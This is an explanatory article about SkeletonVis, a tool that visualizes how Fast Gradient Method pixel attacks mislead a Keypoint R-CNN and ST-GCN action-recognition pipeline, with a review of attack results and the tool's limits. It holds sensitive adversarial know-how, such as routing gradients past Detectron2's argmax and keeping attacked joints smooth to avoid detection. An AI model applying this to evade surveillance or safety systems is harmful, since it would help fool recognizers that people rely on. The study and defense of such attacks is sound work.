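# SkeletonVis: visualizing adversarial attacks on human action recognition

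## What SkeletonVis is and the recognition system it examines

SkeletonVis is an interactive tool that shows how an adversarial attack on a video misleads software that recognizes human actions. It displays an ordinary clip beside an attacked copy and marks the body joints that a model detects in each frame of both. Haekyu Park, Zijie J. Wang, Nilaksh Das, Anindya S. Paul, Pruthvi Perumalla, Zhiyan Zhou and Duen Horng (Polo) Chau built it at Georgia Tech and Intel. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021) call it the first interactive system to visualize how such attacks work on these models. They presented it in a three-page paper at AAAI 2021, a large artificial intelligence conference held online that February. Chau leads the Georgia Tech group behind the tool, the Polo Club of Data Science, which builds interactive software for understanding machine learning models and large datasets.

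An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output, without changing the model itself. In a video, an attacker can shift the values of many pixels by amounts a viewer would hardly notice, choosing each shift to increase the model's error. SkeletonVis uses the Fast Gradient Method, which computes these shifts in one step. The original video is called the benign clip, and the altered one is called the attacked clip.

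Park and colleagues report that action recognition is already used in home robotics, health care for older people and surveillance. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) gives the example that a system in such settings could mistake a violent action for a normal one.

A developer who wants to prevent this needs to know more than that the final label is wrong. The system that SkeletonVis examines runs two models in sequence. A pose detector finds the joints in every frame, and an action classifier then names the action from the joints of all the frames. Because the classifier receives no video, a change to the pixels can alter the label only by changing the detected joints, so a person who inspects the joints can catch the error before classification. Park and colleagues built SkeletonVis for that inspection. They argue that an effective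 defense depends on understanding how attacks mislead the pose detector.

### Why classify joints and not the video itself

In this field, a skeleton is a list of joint positions, which takes far less data than an image. A color frame of 320 by 240 pixels contains 230,400 numbers, while a skeleton of 17 joints, each with two coordinates and a confidence score, contains 51. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *3D Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* that raw video can raise privacy concerns, and that skeletons reduce these concerns because they show only an abstract outline of the body. Skeletons are also less affected by cluttered backgrounds and changes in lighting, an advantage that Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite in *NeuroPath* along with compactness.

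That robustness covers incidental variation in filming but not deliberate changes to the pixels, because a system like this one uses a model to estimate the joint positions from those pixels.

Reducing a person to joints also discards everything the person is holding, sitting on or standing next to. SkeletonVis classifies actions with ST-GCN, short for spatial temporal graph convolutional network, which Yan, Xiong and Lin (2018) introduced in *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*. They tested it on Kinetics, a dataset of YouTube clips in 400 action classes that Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) assembled and described in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*. ST-GCN reached 30.7% accuracy, against 57.0% for a model that worked from the video frames. Yan and colleagues attributed the gap to the many classes that depend on objects and scenes.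 On 30 classes they selected because they depend mainly on body motion, ST-GCN reached 72.4% and the frame-based model 70.4%, which fits their explanation well.

### From a frame to 17 joints

SkeletonVis detects poses with Keypoint R-CNN, a model from Facebook's open-source library Detectron2. "Keypoint" here means the same as "joint". The design comes from *Mask R-CNN* (2017), which introduced a model for outlining objects in images and showed that small modifications let it locate body joints as well. The modified model scored slightly higher than the winner of the 2016 keypoint competition on COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs.

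OpenMMLab, an open-source computer vision project, distributes a COCO annotation file that lists the 17 joints: the nose and the left and right eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. The list has no toes, heels, fingers or points along the spine. Each leg in the skeleton is a hip, a knee and an ankle joined by two straight lines.

In a video of a person lunging forward with the left leg, the detector first finds the person in each frame and puts a box around them. Within the box, it computes a spatial confidence map for each of the 17 joints, a grid of 56 by 56 cells. Each cell of the left ankle's map holds a score for how likely the ankle is to be there. If the ankle is in plain view, the map should have one sharp peak, and the detector reports the position of that peak as the joint. For the lunging person, it might return a point near the bottom of the frame with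 a high confidence score.

The map tends toward a single peak because of how the model is trained. For every joint visible in a training photograph, the correct answer is a grid with exactly one marked cell. The model spreads its confidence over all 3,136 cells so that the total is one, and training penalizes any share that falls outside the marked cell. Because the total is fixed, a peak in the wrong place reduces the confidence in the right one.

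Two features of this design matter for an attack. *Mask R-CNN* treats the joints independently, with very little built-in knowledge of human anatomy, and it works on one frame at a time. It has no explicit rule against a left ankle that is far from the left knee, or one that jumps across the picture between frames. The detector relies on the pixels to keep the joints in sensible places, which they do in ordinary footage.

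### From joints to an action

Once every frame has a skeleton, Yan and colleagues' ST-GCN represents the whole clip as a single graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by links (edges). Each node is one joint in one frame. Some edges connect neighboring joints within a frame, such as the left ankle and the left knee. Others connect a joint to itself in the next frame. The lunging person's left ankle therefore becomes a chain of nodes, one per frame, that records the ankle moving forward, staying still while the knee bends, and moving back.

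Every node starts with three numbers, the horizontal position, the vertical position and the detector's confidence. The network then updates each node by combining its numbers with those of its neighbors. Within one frame, the rule of Yan and colleagues amounts to

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{W_{g(j)}\, h_j}{n_{g(j)}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers for joint $i$ before the update, and $h_i^{\text{new}}$ is the list afterward. The set $N(i)$ contains joint $i$ and every joint one bone away. The rule sorts these joints into groups, and $g(j)$ is the group of joint $j$. The network learns a set of weights $W$ for each group. Dividing by $n$, the number of joints in the group, keeps a large group from outweighing a small one.

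For the left ankle, $N$ contains the ankle and the knee. In the version that worked best, Yan and colleagues put the joint itself in one group, neighbors closer to the body's center in another, and neighbors farther from it in a third. The ankle and the knee therefore get different weights, so the network can respond to how one moves relative to the other. A simpler version with one set of weights for all neighbors can only average them, and it reached 19.3% accuracy on Kinetics, compared with 29.9% for the grouped version. Adding learned edge weights, which let some connections count more than others, raised the grouped version's accuracy to 30.7%.

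The ankle's neighborhood also extends through time, to the four frames before and the four after, about a third of a second of video at 25 frames per second. ST-GCN stacks nine such layers. Information travels one bone per layer, so by the last layer the position of the left ankle can affect the numbers at the shoulders and wrists. The network then averages over all joints and frames to get one list of 256 numbers for the clip, and a final step converts that list into a probability for each action class. The network labels the clip with the most probable class.

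An error in one joint can therefore affect others. If the detector misplaces the ankle for a few frames, the error spreads along the leg and into neighboring frames before the clip is classified. Its effect on the result depends on the learned weights, and averaging over the whole clip could dilute it.

ST-GCN was the state of the art when it appeared. The best earlier skeleton method that Yan and colleagues ran on Kinetics scored 20.3%. On NTU-RGB+D, a set of 56,000 clips of volunteers filmed in a laboratory, ST-GCN identified 81.5% of actions by people absent from the training data, compared with a previous best of 79.6%. *SkeletonAgent* (2025) and Liu and colleagues describe the systems built since then, which include graph networks with more flexible links between joints, transformers, hybrids of several designs, Mamba models (a newer architecture for long sequences) and systems that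 draw on large language models. Scores have risen accordingly. *Affinity Contrastive Learning for Skeleton-based Human Activity Understanding* (2026) reports 90.7% on the same kind of test with a successor dataset of 120 classes. Zhou and colleagues still describe spatial-temporal graph networks as a dominant paradigm, so the basic design that SkeletonVis examines remains in use, although its particular classifier is dated.

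### The lunge clip and its two labels

The videos in the demonstration come from UCF-101, a dataset that Soomro, Zamir and Shah collected from YouTube at the University of Central Florida (*UCF101*, 2012). It has 13,320 clips in 101 action classes, at 25 frames per second and 320 by 240 pixels. The average clip lasts 7.21 seconds, or about 180 frames. That gives some 3,000 joint positions for one person, far too many to check as a table of numbers. The footage is amateur, with moving cameras, uneven light and cluttered backgrounds, so it is a fairer test of a pose detector than laboratory film.

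The worked example in *SkeletonVis* (2021) is a clip of a person doing a lunge. The system labels the benign clip "lunge" and the attacked clip "exercising with exercise ball".

The second label doesn't match any class in UCF-101. The dataset's official class list, CRCV's *UCF101*, includes "Lunges" and other exercises such as "Body Weight Squats" and "Wall Pushups", but nothing with an exercise ball. The Kinetics list has both actions, as "exercising with an exercise ball" (class 121) and "lunge" (class 184). The two labels in the demonstration match these names, including the singular "lunge", except for a missing "an".

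A classifier of this type can return only the classes it learned in training. The most likely explanation is that Park and colleagues ran UCF-101 videos through an ST-GCN trained on Kinetics. This is an inference from the class lists, but it fits with Yan and colleagues having trained ST-GCN on Kinetics and released the code and trained models. However, their Kinetics skeletons came from a different pose detector, OpenPose, which outputs 18 joints, including a neck joint that Keypoint R-CNN lacks. Using the released model with Keypoint R-CNN would require adding the neck, for instance as the midpoint of the shoulders, or retraining the classifier on 17-joint skeletons. Either is easy enough, and the design of ST-GCN allows for different numbers of joints.

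If the inference is right, the classifier was working on footage from outside its training dataset. Even on Kinetics, it got about seven clips in ten wrong with no attack. A changed label on one clip therefore can't show how often an attack would succeed. Simply running all of UCF-101 through the system wouldn't show this either, because some of its classes, such as "Billiards Shot" and "Playing Tabla", have no counterpart in Kinetics, which leaves the classifier no correct label to give. The lunge is a suitable example because both datasets contain it and the system recognizes the benign clip.

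The classifier learned the exercise-ball class from how people's joints move when they exercise with a ball. It has no access to the picture, so it must have labeled the lunge a ball exercise because of the positions of the detected joints or their confidence scores.

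## How a change to pixels becomes a wrong action label

SkeletonVis shows pixel attacks. The attacker alters the video frames and never edits a joint. In the lunge clip, the left ankle moves because the pose detector misreads the altered frames. (*SkeletonVis* refers to this joint as the left foot.)

A joint attack changes the coordinates after the pose detector has produced them, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the video or fool the detector but does need access to the data passing between the two models. *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a client uploads skeletons to a cloud server and an attacker replaces them there. A joint attacker has far fewer numbers to change but can set each coordinate exactly, while a pixel attacker can move a joint only by causing the detector to make a mistake.

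### The Fast Gradient Method

During training, a neural network uses the gradient of its error to adjust its weights so that the error falls. The Fast Gradient Method leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to adjust the input so that the error rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers in this form:

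$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values in the benign clip, $x'$ is the attacked clip, and $L$ is the model's error on the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, the rate at which the error would rise if that value increased. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. For example, the attack adds $\epsilon$ to a pixel's red value if raising that value would increase the error, and subtracts $\epsilon$ if lowering it would. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* adds a final step that clips the result to the valid range, so that no pixel becomes brighter than white. The attack takes little compute because a single backward pass through the model gives all the signs.

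*SkeletonVis* reports neither $\epsilon$ nor the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of the change. The sign form limits the largest change to any one value, so every value moves by the same amount. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant that divides the gradient by its length instead, which changes some pixels much more than others. *SkeletonVis* probably uses the sign form, since it cites Goodfellow and colleagues, but it leaves "sign" out of the method's name.

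Goodfellow and colleagues explain with a linear model why such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attack raises the inputs that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so every change pushes the score the same way. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.001 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, the shift is

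$$\frac{1}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 0.59$$

In a model that converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, that shift would raise a prediction from 50% to 64%. A change of eight steps per input would shift the score by 4.7, enough to raise a prediction from 12% to 94%.

Changes of the same size in random directions would barely move the score, because the resulting increases and decreases would mostly cancel. If all the weights in this example had the same size, random changes of 1/255 would typically move the score by about 0.0015, almost 400 times less than the attack.

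Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although they allowed a much larger change to each pixel, a quarter of the full brightness range. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave nearly linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. The networks were more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic still shows how tiny changes to many pixels can add up, but we can't use it to predict how much a real pose detector's scores will change.

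### Through the detector and the classifier

In the lunge clip, the altered pixels change the detector's internal features, which changes the scores in the left ankle's confidence map. The detector outputs only the highest-scoring position, so small changes in the scores can move the reported ankle far from the true one. For example, if the true ankle scores 5.0 and a point on the other shoe scores 4.8, lowering the first score by 0.15 and raising the second by 0.15 moves the reported ankle to the other foot. The map covers only the box around the person, so the reported ankle can land anywhere in that box but not outside it. ST-GCN then classifies the clip from the wrong coordinates.

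To choose the pixel changes, the attacker has to follow this path backward. If $s$ stands for the detected skeletons, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_s L$$

The last factor is how the classifier's error changes with the joints, which is easy to compute from ST-GCN. The other factor is how the joints change with the pixels. *SkeletonVis* says it attacks the "combined end-to-end model" but does not explain how the gradient is computed through the detector.

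In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied a system in which one model draws a box around each person and another finds the joints in the cropped, resized image. They judged that attacking both models together would be nontrivial because the cropping and resizing step is not differentiable, so no usable gradient passes back through it. They attacked only the model that draws the boxes and left the combined attack to future work.

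Keypoint R-CNN mostly avoids this problem. It crops its internal features instead of the image, and *Mask R-CNN* does this by interpolating between neighboring feature values without rounding coordinates. If the attacker treats the box as fixed, a gradient can pass from the confidence maps to the pixels. The box's position also depends on the pixels, and *Faster R-CNN* (2015), which introduced the underlying object detector, calls accounting fully for this dependence "nontrivial". However, its usual training method ignores the dependence and gets similar results, so an attacker could probably ignore it too.

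The real obstacle comes after the maps. In Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.keypoint_head*, the standard procedure for analyzing new images includes commands that cut the maps and boxes off from the gradient calculation. An attacker can delete those commands, but Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.structures.keypoints* also blocks the gradient by picking the highest-scoring position in each map. A very small change to a map usually leaves the same position on top, so the gradient through that choice is zero almost everywhere. With the commands deleted, some gradient could still reach the pixels through the confidence scores and the edges of the box.

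The attacker could get around this by replacing the highest-scoring position with an average of all positions, weighted by confidence, which moves smoothly as the map changes. The attacker could also increase the detector's own training error and let the wrong label follow from the wrong joints. The choice affects how to interpret the moved ankle. An attack that uses the classifier's gradient tends to move joints that change the label, whereas one that uses only the detector's error tends to move joints that are easy to misplace, whether or not they matter for the action. The demo paper's description fits the first kind better, but it isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

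### How well pixel attacks work

Shah and colleagues tested single-step attacks on six pose models, which makes their results a useful comparison for the demonstration. Most of the results come from MPII, a standard set of photographs of people. They counted a joint as correct if it fell within half a head's size of its true position, and they reported accuracy under attack as a percentage of accuracy without it. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255, a single step left the most resistant setup with about 75% of its original accuracy. Ten smaller steps, with a new gradient after each, left it with about 20%, and a hundred steps reduced every model to less than 5%.

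They called the single-step attacks surprisingly ineffective. A similar attack cut performance by about 80% in models that label every pixel of an image, compared with about 30% in pose models. Part of the difference arises because joints are scored more leniently.

The demonstration still succeeds with a single step, which is compatible with Shah and colleagues' result. If a quarter of the correct joints go wrong, a 17-joint skeleton has about four errors in every frame, which could easily be enough to change the label of a clip that the classifier only just recognized. Shah and colleagues measured average damage over many images, whereas one clip with a changed label is enough for the demonstration. They also didn't test Keypoint R-CNN.

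Shah and colleagues' closest equivalent combined a Faster R-CNN person detector with a separate pose model, and they tested it on the first thousand COCO validation images. A single-step attack on the detector alone, again with a limit of 8, reduced the score to 69.5% of its original value, and a ten-step attack reduced it to 7%. In one photograph, the attacked system drew human skeletons on giraffes. They regard the damage as a lower bound because they didn't attack the pose model in this test.

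Attacks dislodged some joints much more easily than others. Under many-step attacks intended only to cause errors, the hips kept 3.1% of their original accuracy on average, the ankles 4.8%, the knees 5.5%, the wrists 12.2%, the shoulders 20.0% and the neck 35.4%. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are easier to mislead about limbs because training photographs show the head in much the same place each time, while limbs appear all over the image. The ankle in the demonstration fits this pattern, but one joint in one clip is weak evidence, especially as the percentages come from many-step attacks. When Shah and colleagues tried to move joints to chosen positions, the ankles were among the harder ones, reaching the target 56% of the time, compared with 82% for the hips.

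Shah and colleagues computed a single pattern of pixel changes for each pose detector and added it to every image. With a limit of 16, the detectors kept an average of 9.9% of their original accuracy on images that weren't used to make the patterns. With the contrast increased, most of the patterns showed faint limbs and other body parts scattered across the frame, so the detectors were apparently finding joints in the added noise. The confidence maps of attacked images still had well-formed peaks, but in the wrong places, and their shape was too close to normal to reveal an attack reliably.

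Whether a person would notice the changes depends on $\epsilon$. Shah and colleagues showed 36 people pairs of original and altered photographs. From the ratings, they estimated that the chance of a person seeing a difference was 1% at a limit of 2, 48% at 8 and 78% at 16. *SkeletonVis* describes its changes as very slight, but without $\epsilon$ a reader can't use these estimates to judge how noticeable they are.

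None of these tests included an action classifier, but Mroczek and Kepski (2026) used one in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*. They altered video frames before pose detection, as in the demonstration, and measured how often the final label was right. Their attacker is weaker than the one in SkeletonVis because it sees only the poses that the detector returns, not the gradients. It starts with strong random noise, repeatedly tries small variations, and keeps those that move the detected joints farthest while the noise shrinks. It then carries the noise over to the next frame. The attack takes up to 902 queries to the pose model per frame.

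The experiments covered four pose models and used a random 35% of the test videos in Penn Action, a set of 2,326 sports videos in 15 classes. The baseline was random noise with the same query budget and size limit.

| Pose model | Accuracy on benign clips | With random noise | Under attack | Drop under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.03% | 78.06% | 72.85% | 6.18 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.52% | 72.38% | 66.30% | 7.22 points |
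| YOLO-Pose M | 76.80% | 72.53% | 69.87% | 6.93 points |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.73% | 65.33% | 57.87% | 13.86 points |

The attack did more damage than random noise in every case. Noise alone accounted for about a sixth of the drop for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and roughly half or more for the two YOLO-Pose models, which find people and joints in a single pass. Most labels did not change under the attack, and those that did tended to belong to clips that already had poor poses. The action classifier was not trained on Penn Action, so Mroczek and Kepski had to match its labels to the dataset's classes. They caution that the results measure robustness across datasets. SkeletonVis probably has the same mismatch.

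Some of the damage came from failing to find the person. The average number of lost detections per video rose from 4.91 to 16.32 with ResNet-50 and from 8.63 to 21.6 with MobileNetV2. Both systems find the person first and then the joints, so Mroczek and Kepski could test the stages separately. They ran the pose model on attacked frames but gave it the boxes from the benign frames. The drop in pose quality, measured on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.1316 to 0.0535 for ResNet-50 and from 0.1494 to 0.0852 for MobileNetV2. Bad or missing boxes therefore caused more than half of the drop in the first system and over 40% in the second. Mroczek and Kepski didn't repeat the measurement for action labels.

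Keypoint R-CNN also finds a box around each person before it locates the joints, so a pixel attack could disrupt the box as well as the joints. The demo paper attributes the changed label to a misplaced foot and doesn't report whether the detector missed the person in any frame.

### Attacks on the joints themselves

Most research on attacks against skeleton-based action recognition leaves out the video. In *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019) made the first attack on a graph-based action classifier, ST-GCN, that works by moving skeleton joints. They kept bone lengths fixed and limited how abruptly the joints could move, since a skeleton with stretching bones would be easy to spot. ST-GCN gave wrong labels with high confidence on Kinetics and NTU-RGB+D, even when they altered only part of the body, such as the legs. They also used computer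 graphics to turn altered skeletons into videos, which lowered recognition accuracy too. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* added limits on joint angles and speed, and its attack succeeded every time against two other classifiers while almost never violating the limits.

People often miss an attack on a skeleton, even though a skeleton consists of few numbers. In *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) tested whether 41 participants could notice such changes. On each of three datasets, their attack changed the label for more than 99% of the motions that ST-GCN had recognized correctly. When participants saw the original and attacked motions side by side, they failed to identify the change 81.9% of the time. They also preferred motions with larger changes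 to those with smaller ones when the larger changes preserved the body's natural acceleration, so size alone is a poor guide to what people notice in a moving skeleton. Wang and colleagues left Kinetics out of the study partly because its skeletons already jitter so much that participants couldn't have picked out an attack.

They also found that the attack altered fast-moving and accelerating joints most, which suggests that the classifiers depend heavily on them. In a lunge, the stepping foot moves this way. If SkeletonVis's attack uses the classifier's gradient, this could be another reason the ankle moved, besides the detector's weakness with legs.

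In later work, Cao and colleagues misled ten classifiers by changing only a few influential joints. They also replaced joints irrelevant to the action. A person can drink water while sitting, crouching or kneeling, yet the classifiers often changed their label when only the lower body was different. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that earlier joint attacks leave a noise-like trembling that people can see in high-quality recordings. They used a generative model of human motion to keep the altered movement natural, and participants in their user study found the changes harder to notice than those made by earlier methods. These attacks succeed with joints that move plausibly, so a defense that only corrects misplaced joints would still leave the action classifier vulnerable.

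## What the interface shows and what it can miss

SkeletonVis takes a benign clip and its attacked copy as input, so someone has to run the attack first. The user then works in two linked panels. Skeleton View draws the detected joints, and Timeline View charts how far they move between frames.

### Skeleton View

Comparison View, the first half of Skeleton View, shows where an attack moved the joints in a given frame by overlaying the benign and attacked skeletons. In the lunge clip, the attacked left ankle appears away from the benign one. The figure in *SkeletonVis* points to frame 46, a little under two seconds into a video at 25 frames per second. Mroczek and Kepski use the same kind of overlay to illustrate their attack, with the benign skeleton in green and the attacked one in red.

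*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) criticizes an earlier teaching tool for placing an attacked image beside its original, because the two can look identical. An overlay of joints avoids this problem because a pixel change too small to see can still move a joint by a visible distance.

Split View, the other half, shows how a joint moves over a segment of the video. It draws one dot for each frame, with the benign path above and the attacked path below. The dots become more opaque over time to show the direction of movement. For a lunge, the benign ankle's dots should run forward, bunch together while the foot is planted, and run back. If the detector keeps misplacing the ankle, the dots are scattered instead.

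The shading could be misleading where dots overlap. Ten stacked dots that are each 20% opaque look about 89% opaque, so a foot that stayed still early in the segment could look like a late position. Stepping through the frames in Comparison View would show the actual order.

### Timeline View

A clip of 180 frames has 180 pairs of skeletons to compare, so Timeline View helps users find the frames where the joints move abnormally. Its line chart plots the average joint displacement in each frame for the benign and attacked clips. Clicking a segment's thumbnail highlights the matching part of the chart. Users who notice a spike can move the slider below the chart to that point, which sets the frame in Comparison View and the segment in Split View. Buttons play the video, step by one frame or jump to either end.

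*SkeletonVis* describes the plotted value in words and gives no formula. The description suggests this reconstruction:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{17}\sum_{j=1}^{17} \left\lVert p_{j,t} - p_{j,t-1} \right\rVert$$

Here $p_{j,t}$ is the position of joint $j$ in frame $t$, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance in pixels. If every joint moves 2 pixels, $D_t$ is 2. If one ankle jumps 60 pixels while the other 16 joints move 2, it is

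$$\frac{60 + 16 \times 2}{17} \approx 5.4$$

The average would also be 5.4 if all 17 joints moved 5.4 pixels, as they might when the person takes a quick step. A smaller error is hard to see, because an ankle that jumps 10 pixels raises the average only from 2 to about 2.5. Plotting the largest movement of any single joint next to the average would make both cases clearer.

The curve responds to changes in an error, so it marks the error's beginning and end. Suppose the ankle jumps 60 pixels away, stays misplaced for 20 frames while following the leg's normal motion, and then jumps back. The curve rises to about 5.4 at each jump but stays near 2 in between, so a user who inspected only the spikes would miss most of the bad frames. The errors in the lunge figure are easier to spot because the attacked joints keep jumping from frame to frame.

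If the attack altered every frame of the clip, the spikes in the chart show where the detector's errors changed abruptly. A spike doesn't mark where the pixels changed, although *SkeletonVis* says that the chart helps users find "attacked frames".

### Errors without spikes, and spikes without attacks

If an attack misplaced the ankle by the same amount in every frame, the curve would stay almost unchanged, because the offset cancels when one position is subtracted from the next. But Comparison View would show the error in any frame. An attack could even lower the curve by making the ankle appear to stay still when the foot steps forward.

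*The Surprising Effectiveness of Video Diffusion Models for Hand Motion Reconstruction* (2026) calls this kind of failure "smooth but wrong". It measures hand-joint jitter by acceleration, the change in movement from one frame to the next. Steady motion then scores zero, which removes one source of false alarms, but a constant offset also scores zero.

Joint positions can also become smoother on ordinary video without becoming much more accurate. *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP* (2026) applied a smoothing filter to the pixel coordinates from two pose detectors. All 12 combinations of filter settings reduced jitter in both detectors' output, while average precision, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0004. A system that smoothed joint positions before plotting them would therefore produce a smoother curve without necessarily locating the joints more accurately.

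Spikes have many causes other than attacks. A kick or a jump moves joints quickly, and a panning camera moves all of them at once. *SmoothNet* (Zeng, 2021) attributes large jitters in detected poses to poor image quality, rare poses and heavy occlusion, where something blocks the view of the body. The amateur footage in UCF-101 probably contains all of these.

Systems built for sports have to distinguish such errors from real movement. *SMART* (2026), which reconstructs the poses of soccer players, replaces sudden jumps in a player's overall position with values interpolated from nearby frames. It then smooths the limbs more lightly, to remove single-frame jitter without erasing kicks. Some jumps occur because the system confuses players when one blocks the view of another. In SkeletonVis, a similar mix-up would make all 17 joints jump together.

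The detector may also miss the person, which leaves no joints to measure. *SkeletonVis* doesn't explain how its chart handles frames where this happens. The hand-motion paper breaks its measurement at such gaps, because filling in the missing positions would confuse detection errors with smoothness. Detectors often miss people even without an attack. In *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP*, 16.3% to 20.1% of the annotated people in the test videos matched no prediction, depending on the detector.

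Having both clips removes much of this ambiguity. A kick or a camera pan raises the benign and attacked curves together, so the user can focus on where they differ. A defender in the field has only the incoming video, with no benign skeleton or curve for comparison. SkeletonVis therefore helps users understand attacks they already know about, but it does not detect unknown ones.

A defender could still plot the displacement of a suspicious video and investigate the spikes, but would need to decide how large a spike is too large. An alternative is to compare each joint with its recent path. *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP* does this by measuring the distance between a joint's current position and its median position over the current frame and the previous four, then scaling the result. For an ankle moving steadily at 2 pixels per frame, the distance before scaling is 4 pixels. If the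 ankle jumps 60 pixels for one frame, the distance rises to about 60 pixels in that frame and returns to 4 in the next. The signal is cleaner than displacement because the jump produces one spike instead of two, but a foot kicking at 30 pixels per frame also scores 60. An attacker who expected this check could favor pixel changes that keep the joints moving smoothly, much as some attacks on joint positions already keep motion natural.

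### Whether the moved foot caused the wrong label

*SkeletonVis* claims in a caption that the manipulated foot joints "finally sway" the classifier into the wrong label, but the display doesn't prove that the left ankle changed the label. The paper shows a misplaced foot and a wrong label together in one clip, and it is inconsistent about what moved. The caption names the left foot, another passage refers to the "detected feet", and the figure includes a path labeled "Left Arm Trajectory". If the attack also displaced the arm, the arm could have contributed as much as the foot.

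A developer could test the explanation by replacing only the ankle in the attacked skeletons with the benign one and running ST-GCN again. If the label returned to "lunge", the wrong label depended on the ankle error. Putting the attacked ankle into the benign skeletons would test whether that error alone is enough to cause the wrong label.

The two tests can disagree because errors add up. Suppose "lunge" leads "exercising with exercise ball" by 3 points in the classifier's scores, and errors in the ankle, knee and wrist each reduce the lead by 1.2. Together they reduce it by 3.6, which changes the label. Correcting any one error would restore the right label, although no single error would have changed it. A developer who corrected only the ankle would conclude that it was decisive, when the knee and wrist mattered just as much.

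Running both tests on all 17 joints would give a much stronger explanation and take only 34 passes through the classifier, with no further pose detection. Recording the class probabilities as well as the labels would show how much each joint contributed even when the label stayed the same.

The tests should also treat a joint's position and its confidence score separately, because ST-GCN uses both. An attack could leave a joint in place and change only the detector's confidence in it. The paper describes all three views in terms of positions, so a user would probably not notice the change.

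In *Interactive Scalable Discovery of Concepts, Evolutions, and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, a summary of a proposed dissertation, Park (2022) describes the tool more narrowly, as one that "visualizes and explains how attacks manipulate human joints". The views directly support that description, but linking a particular joint to the label requires the additional experiment.

### Tests with users

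*SkeletonVis* reports no user study and no results across many clips. That is reasonable for a three-page demonstration paper, which is meant to present a working system to a conference audience. Statements about helping users find suspicious frames "more easily" therefore describe a goal, and nobody has measured whether the design achieves it.

Evaluations of comparable tools give some idea of what to expect. You et al. built AdvEx, an interactive display that teaches beginners about attacks on image classifiers. It shows individual images alongside a classifier's accuracy on a whole dataset, and users can change the strength of the attack with a slider. They tested it with 12 people who knew some machine learning but little about adversarial attacks. The participants took a nine-question quiz, went through a five-minute tutorial and used the tool for up to 30 minutes. They then took a second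 quiz, which repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones.

Two of the 12 participants did poorly on basic machine learning questions, and You and colleagues excluded them. Among the other 10, the average score rose from 65.56% to 91.05% overall and from 50% to 93.33% on the questions about attacks. With all 12 included, the overall score rose from 62.04% to 87.28%, so the exclusions don't explain the gain.

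The participants clearly learned something, but the study can't show how much the visualization contributed, because it had no comparison group, the second quiz repeated questions from the first, and the tool came with a tutorial and explanatory text. You et al. argue that no existing tool was similar enough for a fair comparison and that AdvEx is meant to supplement ordinary teaching. A group that spent the same time reading about attacks would still have been a useful baseline.

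They also interviewed seven experts, who liked the tool but sometimes had trouble telling apart images misclassified because of the attack and those the model already got wrong. This problem doesn't arise in SkeletonVis's lunge example because the system labels the benign clip correctly. It would arise often in a larger collection of clips, because ST-GCN has low accuracy on Kinetics.

*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019) evaluated a more complex tool for examining attacks that corrupt a model's training data. In a group interview, four experts found the tool useful once they knew it, but the researchers often had to explain its visual symbols again during the first hour. SkeletonVis should be easier to learn because its skeletons are recognizable and its playback controls resemble those of a video player.

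A randomized experiment on explanations of image classifiers offers stronger evidence about a related question. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), Folke, Li and colleagues divided 160 people into four equal groups. One group saw no explanation. The other three saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the classifier, example images, or both. For each image, participants judged which of two labels the classifier had given. Some of the images were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong.

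Without an explanation, people tended to assume that the classifier was right. The regression results imply that a typical participant correctly predicted its answer for about 26% of the natural adversarial images without an explanation and about 49% with saliency maps. The improvement is large, but guessing between two labels would score 50%. Explanations also made people worse at recognizing when the classifier was correct. On images it classified correctly, the implied score fell from about 97% to 95% with saliency maps and to 88% with examples.

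*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) tested whether crowd workers agreed with the new labels a classifier gave to images altered by an attack. The workers saw either whole images or explanations of the predictions. The paper concludes that explanations reduce the impact of the errors, but a person can agree with a label without understanding how the attack produced it.

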